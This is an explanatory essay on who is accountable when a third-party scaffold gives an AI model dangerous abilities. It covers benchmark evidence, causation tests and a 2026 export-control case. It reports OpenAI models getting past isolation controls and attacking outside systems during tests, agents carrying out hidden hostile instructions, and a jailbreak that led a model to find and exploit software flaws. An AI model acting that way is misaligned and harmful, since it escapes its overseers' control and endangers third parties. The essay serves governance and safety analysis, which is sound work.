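# Who is accountable when a third-party scaffold gives an AI model a dangerous capability

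## Models, scaffolds and the parties involved

An AI model such as Claude or GPT usually works through other software, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model instructions, carries out the actions that its output calls for, and returns the results. The leading AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before release. But anyone with the skill can write a scaffold, and a model that did poorly on such a test in its developer's own scaffold may do much better in someone else's. If harm follows, the company that trained the model, whoever wrote the scaffold and the person who ran the two together have all contributed to it. European law has names for the company that supplies an AI system and the party that uses it, but no clear name for whoever wrote the scaffold, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting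 the Model, Missing the System*, a paper on AI hacking tools.

### What a scaffold adds

A model is a program that takes an input, most often text, and returns an output. It contains layers of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training consists of adjusting these weights. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

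A model by itself answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model's output can include a request to run a command or open a web page, but another program has to carry out the request.

The scaffold is that other program. Its core is a loop: take in a prompt, call the model, execute an action, observe the result, repeat. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats this loop as the minimum that turns a model into an agent. Suppose someone asks the agent to fix a faulty program. The first call to the model might produce a request to open a file. The scaffold opens it and puts the text into the next prompt. The second call produces an edit, the third produces a command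 to run the program's tests, and the scaffold puts the error messages from the tests into the fourth prompt. The model does not change between the first call and the fourth, but by the fourth it has the file, the edit and the errors to work from.

Most scaffolds contain much more than the loop. Gertler and colleagues divide them into eight parts and illustrate each with an agent that does research through a web browser. The planning part chooses the searches and stops when the questions are answered. Memory stores the list of sources and the working notes. Tools let the agent search, open pages, extract text from PDFs and write notes. Standing instructions direct it to prefer primary sources. A sandbox confines it to certain websites and one project folder. Permissions let it read freely but require the user's approval before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file. Another part checks that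 the cited pages support the final claims and keeps a log. The last part retries failed page requests and ends the run at a time limit.

Some of those parts extend what a model can do and others restrict it, and the same author writes both. One restriction can fail while another holds. For example, a program that never leaves its sandbox can still destroy files inside it if its permissions allow that without approval.

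A scaffold can also run several agents at once. One agent splits the job among sub-agents, each with its own model and scaffold. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists roles including manager, planner, coder, reviewer and tester. The models may come from different companies, which makes it even harder to tell whose model did what.

Usage of the words varies. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, though it notes that many people say "harness" for everything outside the model. Gertler and colleagues found that the two do not stay apart in practice, since the running program keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool lists. Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. One word, scaffold,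 is enough for the whole layer. (An "evaluation harness" is something else: the software that sets test tasks and grades the results.)

A model and its scaffold together make a system. Every test of an agent measures a system, or as Anthropic puts it, "the harness and the model working together". The score therefore applies to that pairing of model and scaffold, and the same model can score several times higher in one scaffold than in another.

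### Who makes them and who runs them

The best-known scaffolds are tools for writing software. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex and Google makes Gemini CLI, and all three also train the models that run inside them. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, came from a firm that built its business on other companies' models. Researchers wrote OpenHands and SWE-agent. Claude Code and Codex are closely tied to their makers' models, while others, such as Hermes Agent, accept any model the user connects.

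Outside the big laboratories, companies commonly build scaffolds around another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the companies behind those families and some Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among models from different suppliers.

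Four parties are involved. The developer trained the model and released it or sells access to it. The scaffold builder wrote the scaffold, if the developer did not. The deployer runs the system for a purpose, and may be a business, a public body or a criminal. The person harmed may have had no dealings with the other three, and has not agreed to their terms of use.

These definitions are narrower than some official ones. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined a developer as any organisation that "designs, builds, integrates, adapts or combines" AI models or systems. Under that definition, the scaffold builder is also a developer, and so is a business that connects a model it bought to its own database. A duty placed on "developers" can therefore apply to very different companies depending on how the term is defined.

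One party often fills several roles. OpenAI trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffold and hosts the virtual computer the agent uses, so the user contributes little beyond the task. HubSpot's Breeze agents, also in the Staufer and colleagues index, divide the work among more parties. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot provides the platform, and a business customer configures the agent by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything customers will do with the agents, and customers have no way to inspect the underlying model's behaviour. A deployer may also write its own scaffold, as a capable attacker probably would.

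The parties' roles can change after a product goes on sale. In August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned the model developer xAI, bought Cursor. It renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November but kept the scaffold, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Grok Build still runs models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX is therefore both developer and scaffold builder when a customer picks one of its own models, but only the scaffold builder when the customer picks Claude, which Anthropic develops.

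### Testing and release

Before release, a developer tries to find out the most its model can do. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, building a scaffold and sometimes training the model further on the task being tested. A test result therefore shows what one team drew out with its methods and budget. Riegler and colleagues call such a result a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may draw out more.

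Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes such promises as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model reaches the threshold, further protections follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated policies of this kind in 2025. They word their thresholds differently, and the differences matter a lot when a third party supplies the scaffold.

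A developer can release a model in two main ways. Under hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers, and a customer's scaffold sends it requests over the internet. The provider can monitor those requests, refuse some of them, and close the customer's account. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file, and anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the file, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring.

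A developer that hosts its models can cut off a scaffold's access to them, which it could not do if it had released the weights. On 28 August 2026, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would end the contract that gave Cursor's users access to its models, and would supply no future ones. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November. It said that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and that with large partners it typically relies on custom contracts to secure compliance and "safety at scale". It later extended the deadline, and AlternativeTo reported at the start of December that access continued with no end date announced. No dangerous capability had prompted the decision, but a developer could withdraw hosted models in the same way over a safety problem, if it learned of one.

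### Three questions inside one

The question of who is accountable covers at least three duties: testing the system and preventing harm, explaining what the system can do and reporting when something goes wrong, and compensating the person harmed.

The answers can differ even in a single case. A duty to test applies before any harm occurs, and a company can breach it without harming anyone. Liability, the obligation to pay, arises only after harm, and some liability rules make a company pay even if it took every reasonable care. Contracts and insurance can shift the cost from one company to another fairly easily, but not the ability to test, which depends on having access to the model and the scaffold and some idea of how they will be used.

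Riegler and colleagues deliberately separate the question of who should test a system from the question of who should pay for harm. They argue that whoever controls a system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess it, and in their own experiments that was the scaffold builder. They leave it to regulators to decide who should pay when a scaffold causes harm. Someone could accept their whole argument about testing and still want the model's developer to pay, perhaps because it has more money.

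Explaining and reporting tends to get the least attention of the three. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of their 30 agents. Only four of the 30 had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. They warn that buyers and regulators who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured, since planning, tools and memory also affect how safely the agent behaves.

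### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer's safety policy sets a capability threshold of 50% on a test of cyberattack skill. A model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards before release. The developer tests its new model in a plain scaffold, little more than the loop and a command line, and measures 35%. It releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Months later, an outside firm publishes a scaffold with better planning, better tools and a memory of failed attempts. In that scaffold, the same model scores 80% with its weights unchanged. A customer runs the two together, and the system breaks into another company's computers, causing that company to lose data and money.

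The developer saw a score 15 points below its threshold, but the score in the new scaffold is 30 points above the threshold. Each party has a defense. The developer followed its policy and did not write the scaffold. The scaffold builder published software that can do nothing without a model. The customer combined two available products and could not inspect the model or the tests behind it. How strong these defenses are depends on details not yet given.

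One factor is how the developer released the model. If the developer hosts it, the developer might notice the attack in its traffic, and once the 80% figure becomes known, it can cut off the customer or block the scaffold entirely. If the developer published the weights, the test that gave 35% was its last good chance to withhold the model.

A scaffold may be sold or given away. A firm that sells one has contracts, customers it can warn and income from which to pay damages. A volunteer who posts code on a public website may have none of these and may never learn who uses it. Professional developers also release free code. Seven of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues had open-source scaffolds, including Codex and Gemini CLI. An open-source scaffold can send its requests to a hosted model, so the model's weights need not be open.

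The purpose of the scaffold matters too. A general coding scaffold reads files, runs commands and edits programs, which are all useful to an intruder, but its builder may never have thought to test it for cyberattacks. If the firm instead built ready-made exploits into its scaffold, whether for security professionals or for criminals, it can hardly claim that the 80% was unexpected.

The last party is the customer, who might have deliberately chosen the victim, or might have meant to test its own network and carelessly left the system free to reach addresses outside it. Riegler and colleagues concede that attackers will ignore any duty to assess, so they would keep restrictions on access to models. The harmed company may never identify the attacker, or may find that the attacker has no money, which leaves only the developer and the scaffold builder to sue.

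## How much a scaffold can add

In the running example, a new scaffold lifted an unchanged model from 35% to 80% on a test of cyberattack skill. Researchers can test whether real scaffolds make that much difference by running the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and comparing the scores. The gains they have found range from nothing to several times the original score, and depend heavily on how good the first scaffold was.

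### A small model with and without its pipeline

Riegler and colleagues produced the starkest contrast. They tested whether a model with 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, could find security flaws in a program of about 550 lines. They had written the program themselves and planted nine flaws, each of a different type, along with harmless code that a simple keyword scanner would wrongly flag.

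The full pipeline first had several copies of the model read the source code in different roles, helped by hand-written patterns that pick out suspicious lines. It then ran the program on many odd inputs and recorded which ones crashed it. People had written the starting inputs, and the model supplied variations. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

The researchers then switched off the patterns, the hand-written inputs and a layer that corrected the model's labels. Without them, none of the model's inputs triggered a crash from any of the 9 planted flaws. The model pointed to the right line for 2 of the 9, and named the type of flaw correctly for only one of those.

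The score of 9 out of 9 should be discounted heavily because Riegler and colleagues had tuned the pipeline on those same nine flaws over five versions. They concede that the score would be a poor measure of anything on its own. They rest their case on the gap between the two runs, since no amount of work on the scaffold would help the model once the scaffold's parts are switched off. This reasoning supports the 0, but the 9 still reflects the tuning, and the pipeline might have found fewer flaws in an unfamiliar program.

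Conventional software also found nearly all the flaws. The patterns and hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and another part of the pipeline had already found the one credited to the model's own reading. The experiment therefore shows how much a scaffold can achieve with a model that contributes very little. It doesn't show whether a scaffold adds as much to a strong model, because the researchers tested only one model size.

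### Automated search for better scaffolds

In 2026, Liu and colleagues published AgentFlow, a system designed to improve scaffolds for much stronger models automatically. A program proposes a change to the scaffold, runs the result, reads the logs and crash reports, and proposes another change. Using an open-weights model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The vendor confirmed all ten, and two were critical. The search took seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors. According to Riegler and colleagues, a single model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds.

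The weakest entries account for much of the fourfold range. In an April 2026 listing of the same benchmark, Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, the top ten scaffolds all ran Claude Opus and scored between 65.6% and 84.3%. AgentFlow's scaffold came first, 2.9 points above the runner-up. Each team also submits its own runs, so a leaderboard is not a controlled experiment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, also found large differences between scaffolds with the same model on this benchmark, but could match submission logs to only 55 of the 142 visible entries.

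Finding flaws in real software does not require a cluster of that size or the most advanced model. A security researcher described on the blog of the internet registry APNIC (2026) finding new flaws in foundational software with IronCurtain, the researcher's own open-source scaffold. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Discoveries like these show what a model and scaffold can do together, but measuring how much the scaffold added would require running the same model on the same software in a plain scaffold.

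*HarnessFlow* (2026), another automated search, does compare its scaffolds with a plain one, though on ordinary benchmarks. Across six of them, its scaffolds scored on average 10.89 points higher than the plain one and 3.95 points higher than those from an earlier search method. The search uses grades to choose what to try next, so it needs tasks that a computer can grade. A computer can grade many attacks on software by checking whether the program crashes, but it can't grade most laboratory work in biology. Searches of this kind are therefore likely to improve hacking scaffolds sooner than scaffolds for making a pathogen.

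### Comparisons between working products

Performance also differs between scaffolds that professional programmers use. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks in Cursor, 8% in Claude Code, 4% in Codex and 2% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold.

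The sixfold gap between Cursor and OpenCode comes from six completed tasks against one, so luck may explain part of it. Each task consists of several checks, and the gap is narrower across all 449 of them, with pass rates of 28.1% in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode. The best scaffold also varies by model. GPT-5.1 completed three tasks in OpenCode and one in Cursor. The grading was indirect, because the tests inspected the text of each code change and never ran the app.

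Gertler and colleagues add that the comparison did not give the scaffolds equal computing budgets. Here the scaffold that did worse cost more, with OpenCode and Opus 4.5 at $9.33 per task and Cursor at $3.50. In other comparisons, though, the effect of a larger budget can easily be mistaken for the effect of a better scaffold. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing security flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.7% on one measure in Claude Code. When the testers lifted a cap on the runs, the same model in the same scaffold scored 66.3%. Someone who compared a capped scaffold with an uncapped one would have wrongly attributed this gain of about 27 points to the scaffold.

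METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for a gain from commercial scaffolds and found none. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's own two scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, in which one agent gives advice before every step, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Sceptics suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into them, so METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds.

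METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) available to Opus 4.5 barely changed its time horizon. METR had also found no major improvement in earlier checks on other Anthropic and OpenAI models.

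METR gives reasons why the commercial scaffolds might do better under other conditions. Both are mostly used with a person checking in, but METR's tasks run unattended, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR also adapted the two products only roughly, and thought small changes might bring moderate gains. Still, for a developer that tests in a competent general scaffold, the result is reassuring about the risk that someone will switch to another such scaffold, though less so about the risk from a scaffold built for one particular job.

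### Where the large gains come from

A scaffold built for a particular job can beat a good general one by a wide margin. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests the analysis of spatial biology data, which records where molecules sit in a tissue. Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialised scaffold from Latch. Replacing Opus with Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model in Claude Code lowered the score by only three points, so the choice of scaffold mattered far more than the choice between those two models.

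*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on why gains vary. It tested ten open-weight models, from weak to strong, on three kinds of programming task, using a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and a more elaborate one, OpenCode. When the task was to repair reported faults in existing code, OpenCode's advantage mostly shrank as the models improved. In the Qwen family it fell from about 6 points to 2.67. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the other family, scored 34.3% on these tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

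The pattern reversed on larger, more open-ended tasks. Weaker models could not use the extra scaffolding, and only the strongest gained consistently from it. Hu and colleagues point out that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and touch few files. Developers may also have trained recent models on repair tasks, which would leave less for a scaffold to add.

They then added parts to the minimal scaffold one at a time and tested the models on rebuilding an existing program after running it and observing its behaviour. Sub-agents specialised for that task added 5.91 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.46 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better file-handling tools added 4.57 and 3.54 points, respectively. But general-purpose sub-agents lowered both models' scores. Shortening the record of earlier steps also lowered them, probably because it removed details the model needed later.

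Two cases show what the improved scaffold changed. On one program, the model ran 133 small experiments in the minimal scaffold and passed 25% of the tests, while in the fuller scaffold it ran 43 and passed 68%. On another, it ran only three experiments before starting to write in the minimal scaffold and passed 62%, while in the fuller scaffold it ran 45 and passed 75%. The gain came largely from better-directed effort, and the scaffold raised total text consumption only modestly. One limit on these findings is that Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and cut the steps allowed on the rebuilding task from 1,000 to 300.

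The table sets several same-model comparisons side by side. It includes two older ones that Gertler and colleagues collected.

| Task | Model | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Gain (points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code (SWE-bench Lite) | GPT-4 | 2.7% | 28.3% | 25.6 | Gertler and colleagues |
| Spatial biology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 61.7% | 23.3 | *SpatialBench* |
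| Command-line tasks, top ten scaffolds | Claude Opus | 65.6% | 84.3% | 18.7 | Wizwand |
| Hard tasks in CORE-Bench | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 21.5% | 14.8 | Gertler and colleagues |
| iPhone app features | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 12% | 10 | Tian and colleagues |
| Rebuilding programs | Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88% | 52.33% | 9.45 | Hu and colleagues |
| Repairing code (SWE-bench Pro) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.7% | 34.3% | 0.6 | Hu and colleagues |

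The largest relative gains come from very low starting scores, where the first scaffold was crude or unsuited to the task. None of the seven gains reaches the 45 points of the running example, but three exceed the 15 points that separated the developer's result from its threshold. A 45-point gain is plausible mainly when the first scaffold lacked something essential, as with the bottom entries on the command-line leaderboard or the 1.2-billion-weight model without its pipeline. Points on different tests are not directly comparable, so these gains are only a rough guide to what a third party might add.

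### How long a gain lasts

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues studied ways to improve a trained model without expensive retraining. These include scaffolds, external tools and fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Eli and Joel extended that analysis for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, and call these methods post-training enhancements.

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much a scaffold improves a model's performance. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the computing power used in training to get the same performance without the scaffold. If a model with a scaffold performs as well as a plain model trained with ten times the computing power, the gain is 10. This puts a volunteer's scaffold and a developer's larger training run on the same scale.

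The unit describes performance on an average task, so it is a weak measure of dangerous abilities. A scaffold for breaking into networks might improve average performance very little but help a lot with that task. Eli and Joel would prefer direct tests on benchmarks for dangerous abilities. They say their own estimates of how fast enhancements improve are very rough, and they do not know how well different enhancements combine.

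They do conclude that anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should expect systems built on it to keep getting more capable after release, as people add enhancements. In the table, for example, GPT-4 solved about ten times as many of the tasks with the later scaffold, CodeR, as it did with the early one, without being retrained.

The advantage of any one scaffold can fade when a new model arrives. Using results from a public leaderboard for code repair, Hu and colleagues found that the OpenHands scaffold beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.47 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. Anyone who still has access to the older model can still get the larger gain. If a new model can do in a plain scaffold what its predecessor could do only in an elaborate one, the developer's own tests have a good chance of revealing the ability before release.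 Open-ended tasks are a harder case for the developer, because Hu and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from a complex scaffold on those tasks.

### Scaffolds and safe behaviour

All the results so far concern capability, meaning what a system can do when the person running it wants it to succeed. They don't cover safe behaviour, which is whether the system refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation and stays within its instructions. A scaffold can change how safely a model behaves without changing its skill much.

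Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, measured both how often attacks on agents succeed and how often the agents complete their work. They wrote 128 cases in which an agent doing an ordinary job comes across a hostile instruction hidden in a file, message or web page. They ran each case three times with each of 14 pairings of model and scaffold. Depending on the pairing, the attack succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, while agents in every pairing completed the ordinary job in at least 75%.

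The model GLM-5.2 shows the separation most clearly:

| Scaffold | Hostile instruction succeeded | Ordinary job completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | 12.6% | 92.9% |
| Hermes | 23.8% | 96.8% |
| OpenClaw | 54.7% | 95.3% |

The model did the job about equally well in each scaffold, but it was more than four times as likely to carry out the attack in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In OpenClaw it identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, yet often carried out the attack anyway. Bai and colleagues suspect that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where a message came from and who authorised it, though they accept that individual runs cannot prove this. An AI model graded the runs, and on a sample of 360, its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded matched rule-based checks 89.7% of the time.

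Other scaffolds make much less difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models for social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals. Each model answered with direct prompts and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers in the main study. A simple loop and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points on average, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

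The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into pieces for several worker agents and then merges their answers, and it lowered the score by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may be due more to the test than to the models. Many questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them usually left the workers without the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on several tests. The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the flattery test, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. None of the four tests involves a dangerous ability, so the study provides little evidence of how a scaffold would affect a cyberattack.

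OpenAI found a much larger effect after an accident. Gertler and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI then built a test for that behaviour. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could be more than 100 times lower in a production scaffold, with its standing instructions, than in the research set-up. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies only to that test.

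The two kinds of change can lead to different failures, which matters for deciding who is accountable. A scaffold that makes an agent easier to hijack mainly endangers the agent's user, and can do so without bringing the model closer to a capability threshold. A scaffold that keeps a model in bounds protects people only while the model runs inside it, so an attacker can write a different scaffold that uses the model's skill without those protections.

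## Whether the model or the scaffold caused the capability

A scaffold can bring out an ability the model already had, or it can supply one the model lacked. People often say that a scaffold "unlocks" a capability, but that word fits only the first case. The difference affects accountability because it is reasonable to expect a developer to look for abilities that its own model contains, but much less reasonable to expect it to find one that exists only in combination with software nobody has written yet.

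### Revealed and created capability

A scaffold reveals a capability if the model supplies the skilled steps and the scaffold gives only general help, such as a command line, a place to keep notes or more attempts. If several unrelated general scaffolds bring out the same ability, it probably comes from the model. METR's time-horizon estimates, for example, hardly changed when it swapped its own scaffolds for commercial ones.

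A scaffold creates a capability if its own parts, such as a library of working exploits, supply the skilled steps. Evaluators can test this by substituting a weaker model. If the system still succeeds, the capability did not come from the stronger model.

Many cases fall between revealing an ability the model already had and creating a new one. Suppose a model can plan every stage of an attack but loses track after twenty steps, and a scaffold gives it a memory. The memory contains no knowledge of hacking, and any competent version would work, so in one sense the scaffold revealed the model's ability. But the model could never have finished the attack without some memory, so only the model and scaffold together can carry it out.

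The cause is harder to assign when ordinary software does nearly all the work in a scaffold, as in the pipeline that Riegler and colleagues built around a very small model. The capability belonged to conventional security tools, which would have found most of the flaws without the model, so restricting access to the model would have left the capability nearly intact. It makes little sense to say that this scaffold unlocked the model's ability, since the model had hardly any, and it is also odd to say that the scaffold gave the model a capability.

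A faulty test can also show a capability that neither the model nor the scaffold has. In an early version of the pipeline, the scoring software read the names of the flaws from comments in the source code and reported a perfect score. Riegler and colleagues therefore attribute offensive capability to the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together. They want any assessment used in a decision to restrict or buy a model to specify which component is credited with the capability.

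Whether the model or the scaffold caused the capability also depends on where the scaffold came from. If the new model, starting in a plain scaffold, could write the better scaffold itself, the model already had the capability, even though the finished system might be identical to one an outside firm built.

### The running example in four measurements

In the running example, the developer measured 35% in a plain scaffold and the same model later scored 80% in a new one. Those two numbers show what the scaffold added to this model. They don't show what the model contributed, which requires testing a different model in both scaffolds. Suppose the developer's previous model scored as follows on the same test:

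| | Plain scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 80% |

The new scaffold adds 20 points to the old model's score and 45 to the new model's. The new model adds 25 points in the plain scaffold and 50 in the new scaffold. If the two improvements were independent, the new model in the new scaffold would score 10 + 20 + 25 = 55%. It scores 80%, so 25 points appear only when the two are used together. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is the closest thing in the table to a capability that belongs to the combined system rather than to the model or the scaffold.

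However, the interaction depends on the scale. The scaffold tripled the old model's score but only slightly more than doubled the new one's, so in relative terms it helped the new model less. Real results also vary in direction. Hu and colleagues found that an elaborate scaffold mostly gave stronger models less help with code repairs but more with large open-ended tasks.

### But-for causes and NESS causes

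The usual starting point in law is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here the outcome is a score above the 50% threshold. The new model scores 35% without the new scaffold, and the new scaffold reaches 30% without the new model, so each is a but-for cause. The developer and the scaffold builder can each truthfully say that the score would have stayed below the threshold without the other's contribution, but this does not clear either of them.

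The test produces a strange result when there is more than one sufficient cause. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so neither is a but-for cause.

The same thing happens in the table if the threshold is 25% instead of 50%. The new model scores 35% in the plain scaffold, and the old model scores 30% in the new scaffold. Removing either improvement still leaves a passing score, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the old model scored only 10% in the plain scaffold.

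The NESS test deals with this problem. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. With a 25% threshold, the new scaffold and a model at least as good as the old one are together enough for a pass. With the plain scaffold instead, such a model no longer guarantees a pass, so the new scaffold is a cause. The same reasoning makes the new model a cause.

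Both tests depend on which outcome is at issue. The harmed company cares about the break-in, not a benchmark score. The new model succeeded on 35% of the benchmark's tasks even in the plain scaffold, so if the company's network had an easy weakness, the developer's own plain system might have broken in too. In that case, the new scaffold would be a but-for cause of passing the threshold, but not of the company's loss.

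### Dividing the gain

The but-for and NESS tests determine only whether something was a cause. To work out how much each contributor added, one can use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds when it joins.

The new model and the scaffold can be added in two orders. If the model comes first, it raises the score from 10% to 35%, a gain of 25 points, and the scaffold then adds 45. If the scaffold comes first, it adds 20 points and the model then adds 50. The model's average is (25 + 50) / 2 = 37.5 points and the scaffold's is (45 + 20) / 2 = 32.5, which together make up the whole 70-point gain. The method splits the 25-point interaction evenly between them.

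The result depends on the baseline, meaning what would have been there instead. One baseline is the old model and the plain scaffold. Another is no model and no scaffold. Neither can run an attack without the other, so both score 0% alone and their shares are equal. A third option is to compare the new scaffold with a rival product that was already on sale. Suppose the old model scores 20% in the rival product and the new model scores 60%.

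| Baseline | Gain to divide | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, plain scaffold | 70 points | 37.5 (54%) | 32.5 (46%) |
| No model, no scaffold | 80 points | 40 (50%) | 40 (50%) |
| Old model, rival scaffold | 60 points | 45 (75%) | 15 (25%) |

If the customer would otherwise have bought the rival scaffold, the new model would still have scored 60% and passed the threshold, so the new scaffold is no longer a but-for cause. It is still a NESS cause because it was part of the set of conditions that actually produced the result.

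The shares also depend on the number of contributors. Suppose two firms wrote the scaffold, one the planning and the other the tools, and the system scores 0% if either part is missing. If we start from nothing, each of the three contributors gets a third of the 80 points. The model's share falls from 40 points to about 27, although the system is the same.

The scaffold builder can therefore use rival scaffolds as its baseline, and the developer can use rival models, so each can say that its own product made little difference.

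### From cause to blame

Even agreement on each party's causal share would not settle who is to blame. The electricity supplier and the maker of the customer's computer are also but-for causes of the break-in. The harmed company is too, if it left a known flaw unrepaired. Hardly anyone would blame the electricity supplier, because it had no reason to expect an attack and no practical way to prevent one.

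Blame depends on facts that the four scores don't measure. A firm that built its scaffold to break into networks and a volunteer who wrote a general-purpose coding tool might raise a model's score by the same 45 points, but only the firm intended to add that ability. Blame also depends on who could have known about the 80%, who could have stopped the system once the figure came out, and whether anyone broke a rule or a promise. The customer's choice to attack may matter most, and courts sometimes treat such an act as a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier parties of liability.

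Causation still matters, since it is usually unfair to make someone answer for harm they did not contribute to. But ruling those people out still leaves many candidates. Riegler and colleagues connect this to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody clearly answers for it. That is partly why they base the duty to assess a system on control and foresight rather than on a share of the score.

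### The export-control order of June 2026

A dispute over the choice of baseline arose in June 2026, after the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June, and both share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

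On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

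The government gave little public explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quoted a US official confirming that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but quoted no technical reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not detail the security concern either. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

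Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reported that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic did not deny that the method worked, but argued that the result added nothing to what attackers already had. In its tests, less capable models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

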